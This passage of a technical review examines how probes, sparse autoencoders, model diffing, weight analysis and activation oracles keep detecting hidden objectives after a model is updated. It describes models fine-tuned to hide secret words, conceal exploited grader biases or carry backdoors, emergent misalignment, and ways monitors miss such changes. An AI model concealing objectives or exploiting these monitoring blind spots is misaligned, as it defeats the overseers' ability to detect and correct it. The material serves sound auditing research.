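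Some transfers failed badly. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem correctly. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original group, transferred probes scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.787, so the model did contain the information that the transferred probes failed to detect. Only a test with labels from the new model revealed this failure.

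*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes another approach, in which each model gets a pair of trained adapters that connect its activations to a shared space. Probes trained in that space on four models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on a fifth, an OLMo model, with no change to their weights or thresholds. However, one new model is not enough to show how often the method fails.

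### Updating a feature dictionary

Training a new SAE for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so a developer would prefer to adjust the old one. In the 2024 Mistral-7B study, researchers trained the base model's SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. On this first attempt, the adjusted SAE reconstructed those activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active features. It also handled the unusually large activations on which the old SAE had failed.

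They didn't check whether the features remained easy to interpret, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. A feature keeps its number in the dictionary even when further training changes its direction, so a developer may go on using a description that no longer fits. The developer should at least compare each feature's direction before and after the training, and have a judge re-score the descriptions of features whose direction changed.

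A map between activations can also move a dictionary to a model of a different size. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two affine maps between a small and a large model, one in each direction. To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, they mapped the large model's activation to the small model's space, applied the dictionary, and mapped the result back. Since the maps are affine, this is equivalent to applying a new dictionary with transformed weights.

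The transferred dictionary performed poorly by itself, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained when moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. One reason is that everything has to pass through the small model's shorter activations, which can't hold all the directions of the large model. The dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, this saved 30–50% of the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance, even after counting the computation used for the maps. For small dictionaries, the maps took more computation than they saved.

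Chen and colleagues also found that success at reading a property doesn't guarantee success at controlling it. Probes moved between the two Pythia models were nearly as accurate on average as probes trained directly on the larger one. But transferred vectors that steer Gemma to answer in a chosen language worked well for some languages and badly for others. Repaired features therefore need to be tested for steering as well as for reading accuracy.

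### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with hundreds of probes may not have time to test them all after every update. Duan trained models to predict how much AUC each probe would lose, using only information available before testing the updated model. The inputs were:

- the subject model, monitor, layer and type of update, including whether the update targeted the monitored property
- the probe's original performance, such as its AUC and how many positive cases it caught at a low false-alarm rate
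- the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the averages of the two classes and how widely each class spread

The baselines were eight lookup tables, which predict the average loss seen in similar past cases, such as those with the same update and layer. Duan held out part of the data, trained on the rest, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship). Before looking at the results, Duan defined success as beating the best table by at least 0.05 in at least two of four tests.

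| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One type of update | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictor passed three tests but failed the one for a new model. The study included only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other, and a larger study might get a different result. For now, a developer can't rely on Duan's predictor for a different model. The margin for a new monitor is also fragile, because Duan compared the best of 16 combinations of method and inputs with the best of eight tables.

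The predictor is useful for choosing what to test first. Duan re-tested only the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the comparison methods did. Most of the predictive power came from basic facts about the update and the monitor, which alone gave a rank correlation of 0.669. Adding everything else raised it only to 0.703. A developer who keeps records of which probes failed after which updates could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple table.

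The predictor can't establish that a probe still works. Its average error was about 0.024, while the median loss after LoRA was 0.037, so a probe predicted to lose little could easily have lost 0.05. The predictor also uses no measurements from the new checkpoint. If a developer trains two safety adapters with the same description, one on good data and one on data that an attacker has corrupted, it makes the same prediction for both. Duan describes it as triage and says that it must not replace testing.

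### When a repair hides a real change

Realignment uses what the old checkpoint computed as the correct answer. This is reasonable for a property of the text, such as whether it contains a phone number, but it can be badly wrong for a property of the model's own state. For example, Nutter and colleagues' training made a model more inclined to believe that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real. A map fitted on prompts about fictional companies would pair the model's new activations with ones from before this change, so the repaired probe could report what the model used to believe.

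The same could happen in the coding-assistant example. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to hide failed tests, and many of the realignment prompts ask it to fix code. The old checkpoint was honest on these prompts, so a map fitted on them would tend to translate the new, deceptive state into an honest one. A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the map on ordinary text unrelated to the monitored behaviour. But if some prompts trigger a change nobody knows about, the developer can't deliberately leave them out.

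A map may also restore a score by using different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined the first layers of one image model to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer. One model had been trained only on plain coloured images, and the other classified handwritten digits. Although its input contained no digits, the combined model sorted the colours into the digit classifier's ten categories with 100% accuracy, and the method also worked with clusters of random noise.

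Smith and colleagues trained the connecting layer on the correct categories, so it could learn the answers. Realignment doesn't use these labels, and Duan's shuffled pairs show that it can't produce a good score from just any pairs. A milder version of the problem remains. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a connecting layer can exploit cues that neither model had learned to use, and that checking compatibility in both directions substantially reduces this.

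Suppose the harmful requests in a probe's alignment prompts nearly always contain alarming words. If the new checkpoint still encodes those words but no longer clearly encodes harmful intent, least squares will use the words to predict the old scores. The repaired probe would have a good AUC on similar prompts but would flag "How can I kill a Python process?" Testing it on prompts that separate harmful intent from alarming words, such as those in XSTest, would expose this problem.

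Old labelled data may also leave out some of the behaviour the developer wants to detect, which limits both retrained and realigned probes. If the developer's examples of deception are all false statements about facts, an AUC of 0.95 on them does not show whether the probe would detect a model that omits a failed test from its report.

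## Comparing two versions of a model to find new behaviour

Even a well-repaired probe can miss behaviour that an update has added, so findings that a model lacks something go out of date fastest. The claim that a model has no hidden objective covers every objective it could have, but the auditor supported it with prompts and questions that seemed worth trying on the old checkpoint. The auditor had no reason to look for something that only a later update would add.

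The risk also builds up over several updates. Suppose an audit leaves a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and each later update has a 2% chance of adding one. If the updates are independent and never remove an objective, the chance that the model has one after k updates is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98ᵏ

This rises from 5% to 14% after five updates and 22% after ten, even if the original audit was faultless. These numbers are invented, and a developer might object that 2% is far too high for a small update, but research on emergent misalignment suggests that the size of an update is a poor guide to its effects.

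### Small updates with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazi ideology and advised someone unhappy with her husband to hire a hitman. On questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The fine-tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so an auditor who repeated only a refusal test could have missed the change.

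Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explained the code was for a purpose such as teaching. These models didn't show similar misbehaviour, though that result depended on the test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data does misbehave when the prompts contain cues from its training.

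The same problem arises when bad examples are only part of the training data, as they usually would be in practice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. Further training on up to 10,000 benign examples didn't remove the effect.

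By late 2026, researchers had produced emergent misalignment in many models and were trying to measure it more reliably. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They then tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, excluding questions from the same domain as the training data. Their score is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if the model misbehaves as often as possible. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

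Domingues and colleagues also asked the eight questions that most earlier studies used. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions, although the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, a developer who repeats the standard questions after an update and finds nothing has weak grounds for saying the model has not changed.

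A small update can have such a broad effect partly because the model already contains what it needs to misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. An update may therefore only need to make the model use these directions more, and a tool that searches for new concepts could miss this change.

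### Reading the average change in activations

Model diffing directly compares two versions of a model, in the hope of finding behaviour that no existing test covers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens it to version control, which lets programmers review only the lines that changed. Diffing can also be done without examining a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe differences in behaviour did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

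The simplest method that uses internals subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in five steps:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models and save the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
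3. Convert each average difference into words, for instance by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and recording which tokens the model predicts.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts. The multiple is the largest that keeps the answers coherent.
5. Give the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for and can test its guesses by questioning both models.

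Averaging the differences between the two versions over many texts cancels those that vary from text to text and keeps those that are the same everywhere. For example, when a model was fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the differences translated into words such as "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with cakes.

The researchers tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Another language model graded the agent's guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic, while higher grades required specifics.

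| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder, Slocum and colleagues doubt that these rates apply to realistic training and suspect that the models had overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's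 average grade never rose above 2. In some models the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so the agent had less to find.

Averaging also hides rare changes. If an update moves the activation by 50 units on one text in 10,000 and doesn't change it on the others, the average moves by only 0.005 units. If the change occurs only with a trigger phrase that none of the texts contains, the average doesn't move at all. The method is therefore badly suited to finding behaviour that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data, as in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

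*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A token can reach the top of the ranking even if the model would almost never write it. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, including when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

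Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that graders like recipes with chocolate. The researchers could match tokens to a list of the beliefs, but an auditor without that list would have to work out what "chocolate" meant. The tokens also depended on the text used. Colour words, which related to a belief about Spanish answers, emerged only with Spanish or multilingual text.

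How a model learned a behaviour also affects whether diffing can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under each method. They also distilled the habits into further models. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but 16.3% in the distilled ones, and methods that used activation differences showed a similar decline. Habits were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal post-training data instead of adding them at the end.

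Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a habit, which conflicts with the findings of Minder, Slocum and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit constant, while mixing had weakened some of the false beliefs in the earlier study. Developers therefore can't assume that one detection rate applies to all updates, even updates that produce the same behaviour.

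### Crosscoders and concepts that only look new

A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a kind of SAE that learns one feature dictionary for two models. Each feature has one activity level, fⱼ, but two directions, aⱼ in the base model and cⱼ in the chat model:

base activation ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If aⱼ has a length of zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, so it seems to represent a concept that fine-tuning added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are not new at all. The cause is the penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep few features active:

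fⱼ × (|aⱼ| + |cⱼ|)

This penalty produces two artifacts. In complete shrinkage, the base model uses a concept so weakly that the penalty for including it outweighs the benefit. Suppose a feature has fⱼ = 1 and correct length t, and training chooses the length x that minimises (t − x)² + λx, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept with a length of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 2.5 and 0, so the shared concept wrongly appears to be new in the chat model.

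In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not favour the accurate description. An auditor who looked only at the chat model's half would again think the concept was new.

Minder and colleagues test whether the chat direction of a seemingly new feature also helps to explain the base model's activations. If it does, the feature fails the test. They also revise the crosscoder by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only the most active features in each batch of text. This discourages splitting a concept into two features, because the split would use up two of the limited places. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder marked as new failed the test, while most of those from the revised version passed.

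These artifacts are false alarms, which waste an auditor's time. Missed changes are more serious when the auditor concludes that a behaviour is absent. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that crosscoders tend to favour shared features because these help to reconstruct both models. In simulations with known concepts, the crosscoders learned concepts unique to one model later than shared ones. Reserving some features for each model recovered more of the unique concepts but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this design to compare models with different architectures, and found a feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B but is absent from Llama-3.1-8B.

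A crosscoder also leaves out part of the change. Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of every feature to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over full answers, this closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap by itself. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in new situations. Emergent misalignment seems to involve old concepts, so an accurate list of new features could still omit the change that matters.

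### Looking for harmful training in the weights

An auditor can also compare the weights without running the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests.

They first fine-tune copies of a trusted base model on three kinds of examples: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary tasks. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy's gives its update, which they treat as one long vector. They average the updates from harmful training to get a harmful reference, C, and combine the refusal and ordinary-task averages into a harmless reference, N. For an unknown checkpoint, they find the non-negative numbers p and q that bring pC + qN as close as possible to its update. The score is

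s = p / (p + q)

For example, if p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score shows a position between the two references, and Bao and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of harmful training examples.

Even so, the score rises very consistently with the share of harmful examples, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992 on 760 checkpoints from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The score also separated models trained to comply with prompts from models trained to refuse the same prompts, so it tracks what a model learned to do and not just which prompts were in its training data. Checkpoints with higher scores were generally easier to attack with known methods for bypassing safety training, with correlations of 0.716 to 0.931.

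The ordering also transfers between training methods. References built with LoRA ranked checkpoints from full fine-tuning with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991, and references built with full fine-tuning ranked LoRA checkpoints with correlations of 0.936 to 0.991. Changing the learning rate or the length of training barely affected the ranking. But such changes can shift the scores, so an auditor who uses a fixed threshold needs to check it for each kind of training.

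| What TRACE had to detect | Average AUC over four models |
|---|---|
| Harmful training on the same data sources as the references | 0.911 |
| Compliance instead of refusal on identical prompts | 0.988 |
| Harmful training on a different data source | 1.000 |
| Harmful training on newly built datasets | 1.000 |
| A backdoor, using the original references | 0.232 |
| A backdoor, after adding backdoored models to the references | 0.721 |

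The backdoored models gave toxic answers to nearly every prompt containing a trigger word and behaved normally otherwise. An AUC of 0.232 is worse than guessing, so TRACE usually scored these models lower than the harmless ones. Adding examples of the same backdoor helped, but an auditor has such examples only after thinking of the attack. Bao and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover updates made by reinforcement learning.

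### Whether a clean diff could let an earlier audit stand

A full audit takes much more work than a diff, so a developer might want to audit checkpoint A once and rely on diffs after that. In the coding-assistant example, the argument would run as follows:

1. A sound audit of checkpoint A found no hidden objective.
2. The diff compares A with the exact version of checkpoint B that the developer will deploy.
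3. If B had a hidden objective that A lacked, the diff would reveal it.
4. The diff reveals no hidden objective.
5. Therefore, the audit's finding also holds for B.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the developer can establish the second premise by checking that the files match. The first needs care because a diff can't correct a mistake in the original audit, so B's audit can be no better than A's. If A already had a hidden objective that the auditor missed, B probably has it too, and subtracting one model from the other removes most of the evidence of it.

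Deciding whether the diff reveals anything also takes judgement. A model fine-tuned on a company's code will show many differences related to code, so a "clean" diff can only mean one where every difference has an innocent explanation. A strong, expected change could also hide a weaker one. Kocher and colleagues partly address this by grouping tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, the groups largely separated the two topics.

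The assumption that the diff would reveal whatever matters is weak, because the high success rates come from test models with narrow training or from a search for one known kind of harm. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of adding a hidden objective, and the diff never raises a false alarm. If the diff detects 91% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects a third of them, as Kocher and colleagues' method did with the false beliefs, the chance is still about 7%. The diff may provide almost no evidence about an objective that depends on a trigger missing from the test prompts.

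An auditor therefore shouldn't carry a general finding of absence over to a new checkpoint just because the diff is clean. If the developer has tested the method on similar updates, a clean diff can support a narrower claim, such as that B shows no sign of supervised training to comply with harmful requests. A diff that finds something is more useful, because the auditor can test the result by steering and then focus the new audit on it.

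Developers could strengthen the weak premise by testing the diff on known hidden behaviours. They could train these behaviours into copies of A, using the same methods and data mixture as the real update, and count how many the diff finds. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that the test should include distilled models and behaviours worked into the normal training data, since these are often the hardest to detect. The detection rate would apply only to the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to plant.

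## Language models trained to read activations, before and after retraining

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models that turn activations into plain-language text, which makes them attractive for searching a new checkpoint. Unlike a general-purpose explainer, each is trained on the activations of a particular subject model. When that model changes, the developer can keep the old interpreter or train a new one. Retraining usually works for probes, but in one experiment, an oracle retrained on a model with a secret became much worse at reading that secret.

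### How an activation oracle works

For open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues build an oracle by adding a LoRA adapter to a copy of the subject model and training only the adapter. To use the oracle, an auditor runs a text through the subject model and saves K activations from one layer. The auditor then writes a prompt with the layer number, K question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Just after the oracle's second layer, the software changes the activation hᵢ at each placeholder:

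hᵢ′ = hᵢ + |hᵢ| × vᵢ / |vᵢ|

Here vᵢ is the subject's activation. The added vector has the direction of vᵢ and the length of hᵢ, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or differences between two models' activations, without recalibration.

The training data has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage and predicts the words before or after it. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about a model's instructions. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B, so most developers could train a new oracle for each major checkpoint.

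The training doesn't teach an oracle to express uncertainty, so it often guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10% in either direction. Anyone reporting a finding from an oracle should therefore record the exact question as part of the procedure.

### How a natural language autoencoder differs

With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor doesn't ask a question. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average of

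|h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction ĥ is closer to the activation h, so its text has to carry information about h.

Both models start as copies of the subject, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from these copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They now first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

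An autoencoder isn't given a question, so its description can include something the auditor hadn't thought of. It also can't take an idea from the question, as an oracle could when asked whether the model believes its user is Russian. But autoencoders need far more computation. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so running the autoencoder on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

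The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training doesn't seem to fix the invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specifics, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

### Evidence for keeping the old interpreter

Karvonen and colleagues applied oracles trained on the original models to fine-tuned copies, so their main tests measure how well an old oracle reads information that a later update added.

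| What fine-tuning added | Accuracy of the old oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A habit of secretly following coded instructions in the prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about 100 fictional people, in open-weight models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy of the model used as an oracle |

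In the third test, the prompt contained only a person's name, and the researchers had shuffled the facts so that the name gave no clue to details such as a favourite food. The oracle must therefore have read something that existed only in the fine-tuned weights. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an oracle reached 35% on the same test.

The oracles could also interpret differences between activations from before and after fine-tuning, although they had not been trained on such differences. On six models trained to give bad advice, an auditing agent that used the oracle's answers earned an average grade of 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the topic of the training. This matched the grade of an agent that used the activation-difference method of Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues.

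These tests show that an old oracle can remain useful, but not how much worse it performs than a new one, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train oracles on the fine-tuned models. The low score for facts may be due to the fine-tuned models rather than the oracle. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so they may not encode the facts robustly. The updates were also narrow, and the researchers caution that realistic post-training changes a model in more ways.

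### An oracle that learned to leave out a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested what happens when a developer retrains the oracle. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, while strict copies also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. Half of each group trained only on data about the hidden word, and the other half on an equal mix of this data and ordinary conversations.

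Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and from its fine-tuned copies. They used the same questions and procedure and changed only the source of the activations. In each test, they took activations from a subject's response and asked the oracle for the secret word.

The original oracle gave the exact word 94% of the time on cooperative subjects trained only on hidden-word data. Oracles retrained on a subject with a different word scored 71%, and those retrained on a subject with the same word scored 35%. These figures match the paper's detailed results only for prompts that ask for a hint, although the paper describes them as averages over all types of prompt.

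The detailed results also show how much the effect depends on the setting. In the table, a "neutral reply" is a fixed sentence, such as "I understand", that contains no clue to the word. Percentages are averages over the five words.

| Subjects | Response | Original oracle | Retrained, different word | Retrained, same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, hidden-word data only | Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
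| Cooperative, hidden-word data only | Neutral reply | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary data | Hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary data | Neutral reply | 84% | 33% | 15% |
| Strict, hidden-word data only | Hint | 44% | 39% | 37% |
| Strict, hidden-word data only | Neutral reply | 2% | 2% | Under 1% |

Retraining caused both a general decline and a loss specific to the matching word. In the first row, the oracle lost 59 percentage points. It also lost 23 of these when it learned from a subject with a different word, so those 23 are general and the other 36 are word-specific. With neutral replies, where the oracle can't infer the word from a clue, most of the loss is general. Bersia and Gaintseva emphasise the word-specific loss, but both matter to a developer.

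Performance on hints falls much less when half of the subject's training data is ordinary conversation. That mix is closer to how developers update real models, so the fall from 94% to 35% is probably a poor estimate for a typical update. The gap is also small for strict subjects, but the original oracle performed much worse on them to begin with. It almost never found the word when strict subjects faced direct attempts to extract it.

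A further test shows that the blind spot is in the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one subject to hide both "leaf" and "moon", then gave the same activations from it to several oracles, so any differences in the results must come from the oracles. On hints, the original oracle assigned an average probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The oracle retrained on the "leaf" subject assigned 0.011 and 0.239, while the one retrained on the "moon" subject assigned 0.069 and 0.143.

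### Information that stayed inside the oracle

The retrained oracles seem to have kept the information without stating it in their answers. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the subject was hiding. On hints, these probes were about 93% accurate in the retrained oracles and 94% in the original, compared with 20% for guessing.

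These probe results may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the same fine-tuned subjects appeared in the probes' training and test data. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the subject instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for their probes on the subjects' activations, and it also applies to these probes.

Stronger evidence comes from the activations near the end of each oracle, which Bersia and Gaintseva converted into a ranking of about 152,000 possible tokens. On hints from the cooperative "leaf" subject, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the original oracle and 8,788 in the oracle retrained on that subject. The retrained oracle gave "moon" a median rank of 29 when it read the "moon" subject, so it could still handle other words.

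Removing the part of the retrained oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as likely. For "leaf", the probability rose from 0.14 to 0.29, still well below the original oracle's 0.63. This suggests that the middle layers help suppress the word. But Bersia and Gaintseva report no matching test on the original oracle, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the blind spot.

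A plausible cause is that the subject's activations contain traces of the hidden word almost all the time, while the correct answers in the oracle's training data rarely mention it. The oracle would then learn to ignore the word. Varying the training questions would test this explanation. If it is right, retraining could make the oracle miss what an auditor most wants to find, such as an objective that is always active.

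The retrained oracle remains confident despite its blind spot. On one set of hints from the "leaf" subject, it gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the original oracle, but gave "leaf" itself only 0.28. An auditor would see a confident wrong answer, with no sign that anything was missing.

### Whether retraining always causes a blind spot

The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, five words and one way of training oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva also added the activations at layer 18 of the oracle, whereas the original recipe from Karvonen and colleagues added them after the second layer, and this difference could have affected the results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every retrained interpreter loses most of its ability.

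An experiment at Anthropic is a counterexample of sorts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in the models that grade AI answers, and had then been trained to exploit 47 of them and conceal it. They initialised a natural language autoencoder from this model and trained it on general text that didn't mention the biases. The autoencoder's descriptions still referred to the biases, and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study that had "discovered" them. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without searching the model's training data.

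So an interpreter built from a model with a secret can reveal the secret. But the team didn't compare this interpreter with an autoencoder built from the original Haiku 3.5, so the result doesn't show that retraining was better than keeping an old interpreter. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the subject, so its weights contained knowledge of the biases, and some descriptions could in principle have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. Such descriptions would still help an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but they would be misleading about what the model was representing at a particular moment.

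The autoencoder's training objective can also leave a blind spot. If every activation contains the same component, the reconstructor can learn to add it automatically, so the reconstruction doesn't improve when the verbalizer mentions it. The biases may have avoided this problem because they were more active in some training text than in others.

The text an autoencoder produces can change even when the subject model stays the same. References to the biases generally became more common during the autoencoder's training, but they spiked about halfway through, which the team couldn't explain. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced references to individual biases but not to the general idea that the model was exploiting its graders. Two interpreters for the same checkpoint can therefore support different findings.

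### What to do with a retrained interpreter

A retrained interpreter may fail to mention a concept because of what it learned in training, so its old detection rate may no longer apply. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a particular word, and the interpreter never names that word when the model isn't hiding it. If an interpreter with a 94% detection rate doesn't name the word, the chance falls to 0.06 / 1.06, or about 6%. With a detection rate of 35%, it falls only to 0.65 / 1.65, or about 39%. If retraining had lowered the rate from 94% to 35%, an auditor who still used the old rate would be far too confident that the model wasn't hiding the word.

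Ordinary validation could miss this problem. The natural way to check a new oracle is to try it on a collection of models with known secrets. But in the experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva, an oracle scored 71% on other models' words and 35% on its own subject's word, so such a check would have measured the wrong ability. A better test would follow the whole process:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the new checkpoint to have a known secret.
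2. Train an interpreter on that copy, using the same recipe as for the real one.
3. Measure how often the interpreter reveals the secret.

This gives a detection rate for the recipe, and the developer would need several different secrets to get a useful estimate.

The old interpreter is also worth keeping if the new model's activations are still compatible with it. If the old and new oracles disagree about a checkpoint, the auditor has a reason to investigate with another method, such as a probe or a steering test. For an adapter-based oracle, the developer has to keep the old model's weights as well as the adapter, because attaching the old adapter to the new weights would create another untested interpreter.

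### Production use at Anthropic

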